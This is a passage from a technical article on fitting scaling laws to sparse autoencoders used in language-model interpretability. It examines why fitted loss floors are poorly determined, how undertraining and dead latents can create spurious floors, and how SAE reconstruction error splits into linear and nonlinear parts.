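In an invented example, the losses are 0.40, 0.34 and 0.295. The numerator is 0.1180 − 0.1156 = 0.0024, the denominator is 0.695 − 0.680 = 0.015, and B is 0.16. The numerator and denominator are both small differences between much larger numbers, so a small change in one loss changes B a lot. In the table, the first two losses stay fixed, the third varies, and each step represents an eightfold increase in width.

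| Third loss | Floor B | Exponent α | Predicted loss after another eightfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.289 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.246 |
| 0.290 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.248 |
| 0.295 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.261 |
| 0.300 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.273 |

Raising the last loss by 0.005, less than 2%, moves the fitted floor from 0.16 to 0.22. Lowering it by the same amount moves the floor to 0.04, and lowering it by 0.006 removes the floor. The predictions for the next width vary much less, so a fitted curve can be good enough for planning the next SAE even when its asymptote is nearly arbitrary.

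A small error in the third loss changes B by 1/(1 − q)² times that error, or 16 times in this example. The multiplier for the middle loss is larger in magnitude, at −24. If each of the three losses has an independent random error of about 0.002, B has an error of about 0.06. Measuring seven widths over the same 64-fold range lowers this only to about 0.05, while spreading three widths over a 4,096-fold range lowers it to about 0.016. Widening the range helps more than adding widths within it because the bend becomes clear only after much of the reducible loss has gone.

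Researchers who fit scaling laws to language models have the same difficulty. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the irreducible loss as the hardest parameter to identify, since identifying it requires large models, large datasets and long training together. For SAEs, it would require very wide dictionaries that have finished training.

### Why the exponent and the floor trade off

In the table, a higher floor always comes with a larger exponent. The measurements determine the average slope of the curve quite well, and a higher floor leaves less reducible loss, which must then fall faster to produce the same slope. Only the change in slope across the measured range can show how high the floor is.

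In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) mapped this trade-off for the formula used here. Using synthetic data, they searched for all the combinations of A, α and the constant that fit nearly as well as the best one. These combinations form a long, curved region, and their predictions diverge as the scale grows. In another synthetic example, two fits came within 1% of the lowest fitting error, but when extrapolated to 300 times the training range, they differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

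Their algorithm calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the predictions of all such near-optimal fits. For a three-parameter formula, each limit took less than a minute to compute. An SAE scaling curve at fixed k also has three parameters, so reporting a range of floors instead of a single value would take little computation.

*Skaling* (2026) fits the differences between losses, in which the constant cancels, and then estimates the floor from what remains. The expression for q above works in the same way. This method reduced the error of the Chinchilla scaling law's most distant predictions from 2.46% to 0.79% on one collection of language-model runs and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. It stops a poorly determined floor from distorting the exponent, but it still cannot determine the floor if the data show no bend.

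At k = 32, the floor of 0.20 in Gao and colleagues' law for GPT-4 depends on a small bend in the loss curve. The law gives a loss of 0.42 at 131,072 latents and 0.30 at 16 million. At 2.1 billion latents, 128 times the width of the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, it predicts about 0.24. A straight line through the first two losses on logarithmic axes, which has no floor, predicts about 0.21, only 0.03 lower. That line does not fall below 0.20 until about 6 billion latents, so no measurement at a smaller width could directly contradict the fitted floor.

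At trainable widths, the bend is even smaller. Under the same law, the loss at 131,072 latents is only 1.4% below a straight line between the losses at 16,384 and about one million. If these three losses were the only data, a 2% error in the loss at the largest width would move the fitted floor from 0.20 to 0.27 or 0.08, depending on the sign of the error. Fitting several values of k jointly reduces the effect of random errors, but not of an error that all the widest SAEs share.

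Leaving out the constant changes the exponent, so it does not avoid the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six Pythia language models with and without a constant. Including it changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and reduces the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. A third parameter would reduce the error somewhat in any fit to only six points, but a reduction this large suggests that the curve really does bend on a log-log plot. Even when the bend is clear, the height of the asymptote can remain uncertain.

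The Chinchilla scaling law is a well-known case of a floor that changed on refitting. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the losses of more than 400 language models with a constant, a power law in model size and a power law in training tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from a published plot and repeated the fit:

| Fit | Irreducible loss | Exponent for training tokens |
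|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without five outliers | 1.82 (standard error 0.03) | 0.37 (0.02) |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the outliers | 1.89 (0.04) | 0.45 (0.05) |

The floor and the exponent rose together, as the trade-off predicts. Five of the 245 runs were enough to move the floor by more than twice its standard error.

The original fit was inaccurate because its optimiser stopped too early. The early stop also produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval for the exponent that determines how best to divide compute between model size and data. The published interval was 0.001 wide, while Besiroglu and colleagues obtained a width of about 0.05. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later found a width of 0.045 from 115 points that it extracted independently.

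### Floors in the Gemma Scope SAEs

Zaher and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths: about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the smaller model, and about 16,000 and 131,000 in the larger. Two widths cannot identify a floor. For any B between zero and the lower of the two losses, there is an exponent that fits both losses exactly. Zaher and colleagues therefore used a formula without a floor at every layer:

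log L = a + b · log n + c · log k + g · log n · log k

They fitted the full six-parameter law, including its floor, only at the six layers that had at least three widths. These are layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model have exactly three widths, at about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. Each width is about eight times the previous one, so at each k there are just enough data to apply the three-point formula and none left to test it. The joint fit has more points than parameters only because it assumes that A, α and B are simple functions of k.

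If a floor exists, a fit that ignores it underestimates the exponent. Zaher and colleagues express the difference through what they call the floor-attenuation identity:

α(no floor) = α(floor) − log[(1 + B/R_hi) / (1 + B/R_lo)] / log(n_hi/n_lo)

R_lo and R_hi are the reducible losses at widths n_lo and n_hi, where n_lo is the smaller. The floor is larger relative to R_hi than to R_lo, so the correction always lowers the exponent.

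The correction is large in Gemma 2 2B. At k = 50, the fits with a floor have exponents of 0.38 to 0.40 at all three layers. Without a floor, the exponent ranges from 0.12 to 0.23 across layers. Zaher and colleagues conclude that the reducible loss shrinks at nearly the same rate at all three layers and the differences come from the floors. If the reported exponents are right, the identity implies the floor makes up about a third of the loss at 16,384 latents in the layer with the steepest curve, and nearly two thirds in the layer with the flattest.

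The identity follows from algebra and holds for any floor the fit returns, so it cannot confirm that the floor is real. The same slope between two widths can be described by equal exponents with different floors or by different exponents with no floors. The evidence for the floors comes entirely from the additional widths at these layers.

Comparing exponents fitted with a floor to exponents fitted without one can also make different models look more alike than they are. At k = 50, Zaher and colleagues' exponents without a floor peak about five sixths of the way through the Gemma models, at a value within roughly 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found at the same relative depth in GPT-4. But the GPT-4 exponent comes from a law with a floor. Between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, that law's average slope is only about 0.10, and this slope is the appropriate one to compare with a fit without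 a floor. When both models are fitted with a floor, Gemma 2 2B's exponents are about twice as large as GPT-4's.

### Does the floor formula fit better than its rivals?

Zaher and colleagues tested the floor formula against three others at the six layers. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that combines the closeness of a fit with a penalty for each parameter. Two of the alternatives replace the constant with a term that eventually vanishes:

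Two powers: L = A · n^(−α) + C · n^(−β)

Soft knee: L = A · n^(−α) + B / (1 + (n/n*)^δ)

In the soft-knee formula, the second term stays close to B until the width approaches n* and then drops towards zero, so the floor is temporary. The third alternative changes how width and sparsity interact. The floor formula had the best AIC at five of the six layers.

This is weaker evidence for a permanent floor than it may seem. The two-power formula becomes the floor formula when β is zero, and the soft knee becomes nearly identical to it when n* is far beyond the measured widths. If all three formulas treated k the same way and the optimiser were perfect, neither could fit worse than the floor formula. The floor formula therefore scored better because the others' extra parameters improved the fit too little to offset the penalty for adding them. A small positive β, which would bring the error to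 zero at infinite width, could fit the data just as well.

Measurements over a narrow range are unlikely to reveal such a β. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows that fitting a sum of several power laws to a narrow range of scales is severely ill-conditioned, so tiny changes in the data can cause large changes in the fitted parameters. It recommends widening the range or using a formula with fewer parameters. The simpler formula is a reasonable choice for predictions near the measured widths, but choosing it does not show which formula holds far beyond them.

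The AIC comparison did not include a plain power law, so it addresses only the shape of the second term, not whether fitting the curves requires a second term.

### How the choice of data affects the floor

The comparison also depends on interpolated losses. Gemma Scope SAEs do not share a common set of L0 values, so Zaher and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the losses at each layer and width and read off the loss at up to nine values of k, from 16 to 192. These interpolated losses are not independent observations, because the 844 SAEs average at most about six per layer and width.

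The interpolation is accurate. When Zaher and colleagues left out one SAE at a time and predicted its loss from the others, the median R-squared was above 0.99 in both models. But if all the SAEs of one width have too high a loss, the interpolated points will be too high too. Adding more values of k cannot average out this error, and the estimate of B depends on comparing widths.

Standard AIC calculations treat every point as independent, so they exaggerate the evidence for small improvements in fit. This would usually favour formulas with more parameters, so it probably does not explain why the floor formula beat the two-power formula and the soft knee. It would matter more in a comparison with a plain power law, which has fewer parameters than the floor formula.

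Zaher and colleagues then removed points they considered unreliable, leaving 193 of the 212 combinations of layer, width and k. One filter removed nine points because the loss rose with width. A second removed ten because the local exponent was implausible or increased with width. A third removed entire values of k at which the exponent broke its trend across sparsities.

Zaher and colleagues defend the filters by arguing that the floor formula cannot produce a rising loss. Wider SAEs should not be worse at the same sparsity, so a rising loss probably indicates a training problem. But removing points that contradict a formula improves its fit, which makes the good fit less informative.

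The first two filters tend to move B, the fitted floor, in opposite directions. If the loss rises at the largest width, the curve appears to have already reached its floor, so removing that point usually lowers B. If the exponent increases with width, the curve is bending downwards, which is evidence against a floor, and removing that point usually raises B. In the three-point formula, an increasing exponent means that L1 · L3 is less than L2², so A and B cannot both be positive.

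This second filter can create a floor from random error. Suppose the true losses follow a pure power law, with values of 0.40, 0.34 and 0.289. If the last measurement is 0.005 too high, the three-point formula gives a floor of 0.14. If it is 0.005 too low, the exponent increases and the filter removes the point, so only the errors that produce floors remain in the data. The fitting formula adds to this asymmetry because it writes B as an exponential, which can never be negative.

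The same filter puts the soft knee at a disadvantage. A temporary floor ends when the loss starts to fall faster again, so the local exponent increases with width. Before the comparison, the filter could remove points that showed this increase. Only ten of the 212 points failed the filter, and some of their exponents may have been implausible for other reasons. But the removed points are concentrated at the two largest widths, about 524,000 and one million latents, which have the most influence on B.

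The fitted floor also depends on how the loss is defined. Zaher and colleagues averaged the relative error over tokens after excluding the 5% with the highest errors and the 5% with the lowest. This keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the average, but the fitted floor applies only to the tokens that remain. If the excluded high-error tokens improve more slowly with width than the rest, the floor for all tokens would be higher.

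Random error alone is unlikely to account for the floors in Gemma 2 2B. The reported exponents imply that its loss curves bend much more than GPT-4's. The fitted loss at one million latents is higher than a pure power law through the fitted losses at 16,384 and 131,072 latents would predict, by about 16% for the layer with the steepest curve and 12% for the layer with the flattest. A 2% error in the loss at one million latents would change these floors by only about a tenth. A systematic error of 12% to 16% at that width could produce these floors even if no true floor existed, and the million-latent SAEs had the least training relative to their size.

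## Can undertraining, dead latents or too little data bend the curve?

Undertraining, dead latents and too little data each leave an SAE with a higher error than the lowest its width allows. This excess does little harm to a scaling curve if it is the same at every width. If it grows fast enough with width, it raises the right-hand end of the curve, and the fitted curve then has a floor caused by the training rather than the activations.

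### How a training shortfall becomes a floor

Suppose fully trained SAEs follow a pure power law, with losses of 0.400, 0.320 and 0.256 at three widths, each eight times the previous width. The table shows what the three-point formula gives when training stops early and leaves some excess loss.

| Excess loss at the three widths | Measured losses | Fitted floor B | Fitted exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
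| None | 0.4000, 0.3200, 0.2560 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.4200, 0.3360, 0.2688 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0%, 3%, 6.1% | 0.4000, 0.3296, 0.2716 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0%, 2%, 6% | 0.4000, 0.3264, 0.2714 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0%, 0%, 6% | 0.4000, 0.3200, 0.2714 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

If the excess loss is the same percentage at every width, the line moves up on logarithmic axes without bending. If the excess compounds at a steady rate as width grows, the line only tilts, so the fit gives a smaller exponent but still no floor. A floor appears when the excess accelerates with width. If only the widest SAE falls short, an excess of 6% is enough to produce a floor of 0.20.

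### The cost of training to convergence

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE with n latents needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. Each token also takes more compute in a wider SAE, so the compute needed for GPT-4 grows roughly as n^1.65. For GPT-4, doubling the width therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much compute. Under the joint law for GPT-4 at k = 32, halving the reducible loss takes 71 times as many latents, and training that wider SAE to convergence takes about 1,100 times as much compute.

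Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must break at some width. Each token trains mainly the k latents that it activates, so with T training tokens, each of the n latents is trained on an average of Tk/n tokens. If T grows only as n^0.65, this average falls as n^(−0.35) and approaches zero as n grows. In very wide SAEs, T would therefore have to grow almost in proportion to n.

The loss can also appear to level off before every latent has finished learning. In the idealised model of Michaud and colleagues, the n-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to n^(−(1+α)), so seeing it a fixed number of times takes a number of tokens proportional to n^(1+α). This grows faster than the width, while the measured number of tokens grows much more slowly, as n^0.65. Since the rarest features contribute little to the total loss, a run could pass a convergence test while their latents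 are still poorly trained.

Researchers who want the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute stop training even earlier. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and chose the training length of the widest one this way. They found that as compute grows, the best number of latents rises somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Wider SAEs on a compute-optimal curve therefore tend to receive fewer tokens per latent.

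### A measured shortfall

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) provide direct evidence that the excess can accelerate. They trained SAEs of four widths on the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with three training budgets and an average of 32 active latents. The table converts their best explained variance at each width and budget into the fraction unexplained. The last two columns apply the three-point formula to their results.

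| Training tokens | 16k latents | 32k | 64k | 128k | Floor from the three narrowest | Floor from the three widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.3607 | 0.3390 | 0.3352 | 0.3270 | 0.33 | None |
| 640 million | 0.3478 | 0.3197 | 0.3005 | 0.2890 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.3470 | 0.3190 | 0.2970 | 0.2803 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Training on 1.28 billion tokens instead of 640 million lowered the error by only 0.2% at the two smaller widths, but by 1.2% at 64k latents and 3.0% at 128k. Koriagin and colleagues conclude that the 128k SAE was undertrained at 640 million tokens, so its error there was not the lowest it could reach.

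The floor fitted to the three narrowest SAEs falls from 0.33 to 0.26 and then 0.22 as training continues. At the smallest budget, the measured error at 128k latents is already below the fitted floor for that budget. These floors are imprecise, however, because each measurement comes from a single training run, and at the largest budget, changing the 64k result by 0.001 would move the floor by about 0.02. The larger gains at greater widths are better evidence of a shortfall than the exact floors.

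Some studies give every width the same amount of training. O'Neill and colleagues did this with their SAEs for text embeddings, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a default of 500 million tokens for SAEs with 16,000 latents and for those with 65,000. Comparing widths this way mixes the benefit of more latents with the harm from less complete training.

### Gemma Scope's training budgets

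In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) gave wider SAEs more tokens, but the increase was smaller than the growth that Gao and colleagues measured. Zaher and colleagues apply the n^0.65 rule to these budgets. Assuming that 4 billion tokens are enough for 16,384 latents, they estimate that an SAE with a million latents would need about 60 billion, nearly four times what it received. The other rows follow from the same rule.

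| Latents | Tokens received | Tokens under the n^0.65 rule | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 4 billion | 100% |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 6.3 billion | 127% |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | 9.8 billion | 81% |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 15.5 billion | 52% |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | 24 billion | 33% |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 38 billion | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 60 billion | 27% |

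The two largest widths received the smallest shares, and Zaher and colleagues suggest that this is why their filters discarded mostly points from these widths. But the filters remove only obvious failures. A wide SAE whose loss is a few percent too high, but still below that of the next narrower SAE, can stay in the fit and raise the fitted asymptote.

These shares depend heavily on the starting assumption. The 16k SAE of Koriagin and colleagues had almost stopped improving by 640 million tokens. Starting from that figure, the same rule gives about 6 billion tokens for 524,288 latents and 10 billion for a million, both less than Gemma Scope used. But the two projects used different models and types of SAE, and Gemma Scope's learning rate was about a quarter of the peak rate in the Llama runs, so its SAEs may have learned more slowly per token.

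The learning rate may also bend the curve. Lieberum and colleagues used one rate for every width, while Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which their SAEs converge falls as 1/√n, or eightfold over Gemma Scope's range of widths. If JumpReLU SAEs behave similarly, a single rate may be too high for the widest SAEs or too low for the narrowest. Either error would raise the fitted floor. Excess loss at the narrowest width makes the curve fall too steeply at first, so it seems to flatten more afterwards. In the invented example above, 5% excess loss at that width alone would produce a floor of 0.14.

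Undertraining would have to raise the loss at a million latents by 12% to 16% to account for all of the floor in Gemma 2 2B. In the Llama runs, the 128k SAE's error was 3% higher with half the largest budget and 17% higher with a tenth of it. With a quarter of the budget, the increase would fall between these, probably below 10%. If these figures carry over to Gemma, undertraining could have raised the floors considerably, but it probably did not create them alone.

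### Dead latents and effective width

Dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so an SAE with many of them behaves more like a narrower one. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents in their three SAEs rose steeply with width:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
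| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The dictionary grew 32-fold from the first SAE to the third, but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold. Plotting the error against dictionary size therefore makes the curve look too flat.

These death rates would not bend a curve through the three SAEs. From each width to the next, live latents grow roughly as the nominal width to the power 0.70. If the error is a pure power law in live latents, it is therefore also a power law in nominal width, with an exponent about 30% smaller. The curve would bend if it also included narrower SAEs with few dead latents.

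Suppose the error is proportional to the number of live latents raised to the power −0.2, and is 0.300 at 131,072 latents with none dead. At 1 million latents, 2% are dead and the error is 0.199. At 8 million, the trend in the table implies that about 47% are dead, so the error is 0.148 instead of the 0.131 a fully live dictionary would reach. The three-point formula then gives a floor of 0.10, although the error would go to zero if every latent stayed alive.

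Treating an SAE as if it had only its live latents is an approximation. Live latents may be poorly trained or may duplicate one another, so the effective width can be even smaller. But latents for very rare features may be useful even if the test counts them as dead. A latent that activates once in 20 million tokens on average has about a 61% chance of never activating in a 10-million-token sample.

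Training methods can prevent most of these deaths. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents in a 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 small when they took no measures against them. They made two changes:

- They started each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction.
- They added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which increased the cost of training by about 10%.

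With both changes, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead. Under the joint law for GPT-4 at k = 32, losing 7% of the latents raises the reducible loss by about 1%, while losing 65% would raise it by 19%. Dead latents therefore probably don't explain the floor in GPT-4.

The risk also depends on where in the model the activations come from. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) evaluated published SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and found more dead latents where the activations had a lower effective rank, with most of the variance in fewer directions. These locations were the attention outputs at every layer and the outputs of the last two MLP layers. Dead latents could therefore explain part of the difference between curves from different locations, even if all the SAEs were trained the same way.

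### Rare features and repeated data

An SAE can learn a feature only if its training data contains it. If a feature occurs in a randomly chosen activation with probability p, one activation lacks it with probability 1 − p. The probability that U independent activations all lack it is

(1 − p)^U

which is close to e^(−pU) when p is small. A feature that occurs once in 10 million activations has a 90% chance of being absent from 1 million of them, a 37% chance of being absent from 10 million, and about a 0.005% chance of being absent from 100 million. Activations from the same text are not independent, so real data usually covers less than its size suggests. Repeating the data does not change the probability, since a feature that is absent on the first pass is also absent on every later one.

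Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of unique activations separately from the length of training. For each width and training budget, they stored a buffer of activations and repeated it until the budget ran out. The buffer ranged from the full budget, with no repetition, down to 1/128 of it. Eight buffer sizes, four widths and three budgets gave 96 runs.

Larger buffers helped up to a point, then made little difference. With a budget of 128 million tokens, increasing the buffer from 1 million to 128 million unique activations raised the explained variance of the 16k SAE from 0.580 to 0.639. With 1.28 billion tokens, the same SAE came within 0.005 of its best result with a buffer of 20 million. The wider SAEs needed 40 million, 80 million and 160 million, or about 1,200 unique activations per latent at every width.

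This plateau appears when the data grows at a fixed width, so it is different from B, the floor in the scaling laws, which describes what happens as the width grows. At the largest budget, the plateau rose with each doubling of width, from 0.653 to 0.681, 0.703 and 0.720. An SAE that has all the unique data it needs can therefore still improve with more latents.

Using the same small buffer for every width can raise the right-hand end of the curve. In these experiments, a buffer of 20 million activations is enough for the 16k SAE but too small for the 128k SAE. Gemma Scope probably avoided this problem. At 1,200 unique activations per latent, a million latents would need about 1.3 billion, and Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs on 16 billion tokens. If their widest SAEs fell short, too few training steps is a more likely reason than too little data.

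Replay could reduce the storage needed for those extra steps. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 TiB to store 8 billion activations from one location in Gemma 2 9B. If replay works as well on that model as in the Llama experiments, researchers could train wide SAEs for much longer without storing new activations for every step.

### The floor that remains

Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for width and data. Written for the fraction of variance unexplained, it is

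FVU = 0.24 + 0.328 · D^(−0.486) + 0.440 · N^(−0.477)

where D is the number of latents in thousands and N is the effective number of activations in millions, which counts repeated activations at a discount. (These units reproduce the published results.) At a fixed training budget with no repetition, the data term is the same at every width, so a fit to width alone would absorb it into the floor. The data term adds 0.044 at 128 million tokens and 0.015 at 1.28 billion, giving apparent floors of about 0.28 and 0.25.

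The fit leaves a constant of 0.24 when both terms reach zero, but this value is extrapolated from an eightfold range of widths, and the lowest error in the experiment was 0.28. The data term may also be too simple. Without repeated data, it predicts that doubling the budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens reduces error by the same amount at every width, but the measured reduction was about ten times larger at 128k latents than at 16k. The constant may therefore still include some error from unfinished training in the widest SAEs.

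Gao and colleagues have the stronger evidence against undertraining as a full explanation, because they needed a constant loss floor even for converged SAEs. However, they do not report their convergence tolerance, and a small excess loss could matter. Under their law at k = 32, the loss at one million latents is only 2.9% above a pure power law through the losses at 16,384 and 131,072 latents. If incomplete convergence raised the loss by that much at one million latents and not at all at the two smaller widths, it could produce the entire floor of 0.20.

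A convergence test can leave wider SAEs with more excess loss, meaning loss above the value they would eventually reach. If training stops when the loss falls by less than a fixed amount per billion tokens, an SAE that converges more slowly stops with more excess, and wider SAEs may converge more slowly. If the excess decays exponentially with a time constant, in tokens, that grows with width n as n^0.65, the excess at the stopping point also grows as n^0.65, or about fourfold for each eightfold increase in width. The agreement between batch sizes on GPT-2 small does not rule this out, because all the runs at one width could share the same excess.

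A sparse autoencoder trained to convergence may still have a higher error than the lowest possible at its width. Training may converge to a poor dictionary, or the encoder may select the wrong latents for an input, and more tokens would not help in either case.

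## What does the remaining error consist of?

An SAE's error on a token is a vector, x − x̂, but a scaling curve plots only its average squared length. We can't tell from this average whether the dictionary lacks a feature or the encoder gave the wrong activation to one it has. Engels and colleagues therefore studied the vector itself and found that a linear map of the activation predicts about half of it. This half shrinks as the dictionary grows, but at the two layers they examined most closely, the other half hardly changes. They suspect that the SAE itself creates most of this second half. If so, a floor in the curve need not mean that the activations contain something no dictionary can represent.

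### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues took SAEs from Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted a matrix M and an offset c on 150,000 of these so that Mx + c came as close as possible to the error vector, then tested the map on the other 97,000.

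The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share was highest for narrow SAEs with few active latents.

A linear map can predict an error that comes from missing features. Suppose the dictionary has no latents for some group of features, and these features occupy a few dimensions that the learned latents barely use. The part of the activation in those dimensions ends up in the error on every token, so a matrix that keeps those dimensions and deletes the rest will reproduce it. But an error that comes from activating the wrong latents depends on which latents were active on that token, so no single matrix can predict it.

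The map does not seem to be simply correcting for shrinkage. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, and a map that returned a tenth of x would make up the difference. The error predicted by such a map would point almost exactly along x, but Engels and colleagues measured a cosine of only about 0.5 between the predicted error and x. A short reconstruction is also not necessarily a fault. The closest point to x that a set of latents can reach is always shorter than x unless it equals x, and if it misses 19% of the squared length, it is 10% shorter.

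The size of the error is even easier to predict than the error vector. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Engels and colleagues could also predict a wide SAE's squared errors fairly well by multiplying those of a narrow one by a constant. Wide SAEs therefore make large errors mostly on the same tokens as narrow ones.

### The part that stays flat as the dictionary widens

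Engels and colleagues then asked how much variance remains unexplained after adding the map's prediction to the reconstruction:

nonlinear FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂ − Mx − c‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The nonlinear FVU is roughly the ordinary FVU multiplied by the share of the error that the map does not predict. In an invented example, a narrow SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and the map predicts 50% of its error, so the nonlinear FVU is 0.15. A wider SAE has an FVU of 0.22, but the map predicts only 32% of its error, so the nonlinear FVU is still about 0.15 and all of the improvement came from the linear part of the error.

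Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B behave much like this example. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear FVU is roughly constant across the widths in Gemma Scope. On individual tokens, too, the linear error shrinks with width while the nonlinear error mostly stays the same size. Knowing the size of a narrow SAE's nonlinear error also slightly improves predictions of a wider SAE's total error on the same token.

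The result is weaker at the other four layers for which Gemma Scope has more than two widths, where the nonlinear FVU falls somewhat as width grows. (The main text describes a fall with L0, but the appendix, which presents the plots, describes a fall with width.) Engels and colleagues call this fall uncertain because Gemma Scope has few SAEs at these layers, and the plots interpolate between them. The evidence for a constant nonlinear error therefore comes from two middle layers.

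Unfinished training could also hide a fall in nonlinear error at those two layers. The widest Gemma Scope SAEs had the least training for their size, and poorly trained latents give wrong values, which probably adds to the nonlinear error.

For layer 20 of the 9B model, at an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues extrapolated beyond the measured widths by drawing a horizontal line through the nonlinear FVU and fitting a power law plus a constant to the total FVU. The fitted asymptote lies above the horizontal line, so on this extrapolation even an extremely wide SAE would still have some linear error, and its nonlinear error would not shrink.

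The nonlinear part of the floor is better supported than the linear part. The nonlinear part is visible in the measurements, while the linear part is the difference between the line and the fitted asymptote, so any mistake in the asymptote changes the linear part by the same amount. If the asymptote were somewhat lower, there would be no permanent linear error.

The covering argument also applies to the nonlinear error, which is never larger than the total error because the best linear map does at least as well as predicting zero. The horizontal line is therefore evidence only of a practical floor.

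### Dense, introduced and absent components

To explain the two halves, Engels and colleagues proposed a model of activations in which only some features correspond to directions:

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + dense(x)

Each y is a feature's direction, and each w is that feature's strength on the token, which is usually zero. The dense component contains everything that does not fit this pattern. It could be Gaussian noise, or features that no small set of directions can represent.

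An SAE with n latents learns the n most common features, though not perfectly. Its error then has three components:

x − x̂ = dense(x) + introduced(x) + absent(x)

The absent component consists of features that the dictionary has not learned. The introduced component is the difference between the learned features as they occur in the activation and the SAE's reconstruction of them. For example, suppose an activation is 5y₁ + 3y₂ + y₃ plus some noise, and the SAE has latents for y₁, y₂ and y₄ but not y₃. If the SAE outputs 4.8y₁ + 2.9y₂ + 0.3y₄, the absent component is y₃, the dense component is the noise, and the introduced component is 0.2y₁ + 0.1y₂ − 0.3y₄. The last term arises because the SAE's output includes y₄, which the activation does not contain.

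In this model, adding latents reduces the absent component and leaves the dense and introduced components about the same. Engels and colleagues identify the nonlinear error mainly with the introduced component, and the linear error with the absent and dense components together. If they are right, the gap between the asymptote and the horizontal line is an estimate of the dense component.

This identification assumes that a linear map cannot predict any of the introduced error. If it can, the method underestimates the introduced component and overestimates the dense one. The identification also assumes that the absent and dense components lie in a subspace orthogonal to the learned features, so that the map can recover them completely. Otherwise, some of them remain in the nonlinear error, which is then only an upper bound on the error the SAE introduced. This second assumption can hold only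 approximately, because a dictionary with more latents than dimensions usually spans the whole space and leaves no orthogonal subspace.

### Two tests with known answers

Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations whose components they could control. To make these, they passed real activations through a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and kept the reconstructions. Each reconstruction is a sparse sum of known directions with realistic strengths. They then passed the reconstructions through the SAE again, masking some of the latents to create absent features. They added Gaussian noise to the SAE's input to simulate the dense component and to its output to simulate introduced error. The table gives the correlation between the amount of noise and the method's estimates.

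| Where the noise was added | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced component |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method separates the two kinds of noise well. But the noise in the output was independent of the input, so no linear map could have predicted it. The test therefore presupposes the first assumption. A trained SAE's errors depend on its input, so a linear map might predict some of them.

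In a second test, Engels and colleagues built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and masked some of the directions to imitate an SAE that had not learned them. The test failed: even without noise, the reconstruction and the linear prediction together did not explain all the variance. As more directions were masked, the explained variance followed a parabola, with its lowest point at an intermediate number.

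A short calculation gives the same shape. Suppose the missing features account for a share f of the variance, and every direction of x contains the same mixture of missing and learned features. The best linear prediction of the missing part is then f · x, which leaves f(1 − f) of the total variance unexplained. This is zero when f is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when f is 0.5. An SAE with an FVU of 0.30 would have a nonlinear FVU of 0.21, even if every feature it had learned was exactly right.

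Missing features can therefore look like introduced error. But they probably do not explain the flat line at the two Gemma layers, because under this formula the nonlinear FVU would fall from 0.21 to 0.16 as the total FVU fell from 0.30 to 0.20. The formula also implies that the map predicts a share f of the error, where f is the SAE's FVU. If the map predicts a larger share, the missing features must be at least partly separate from the learned ones.

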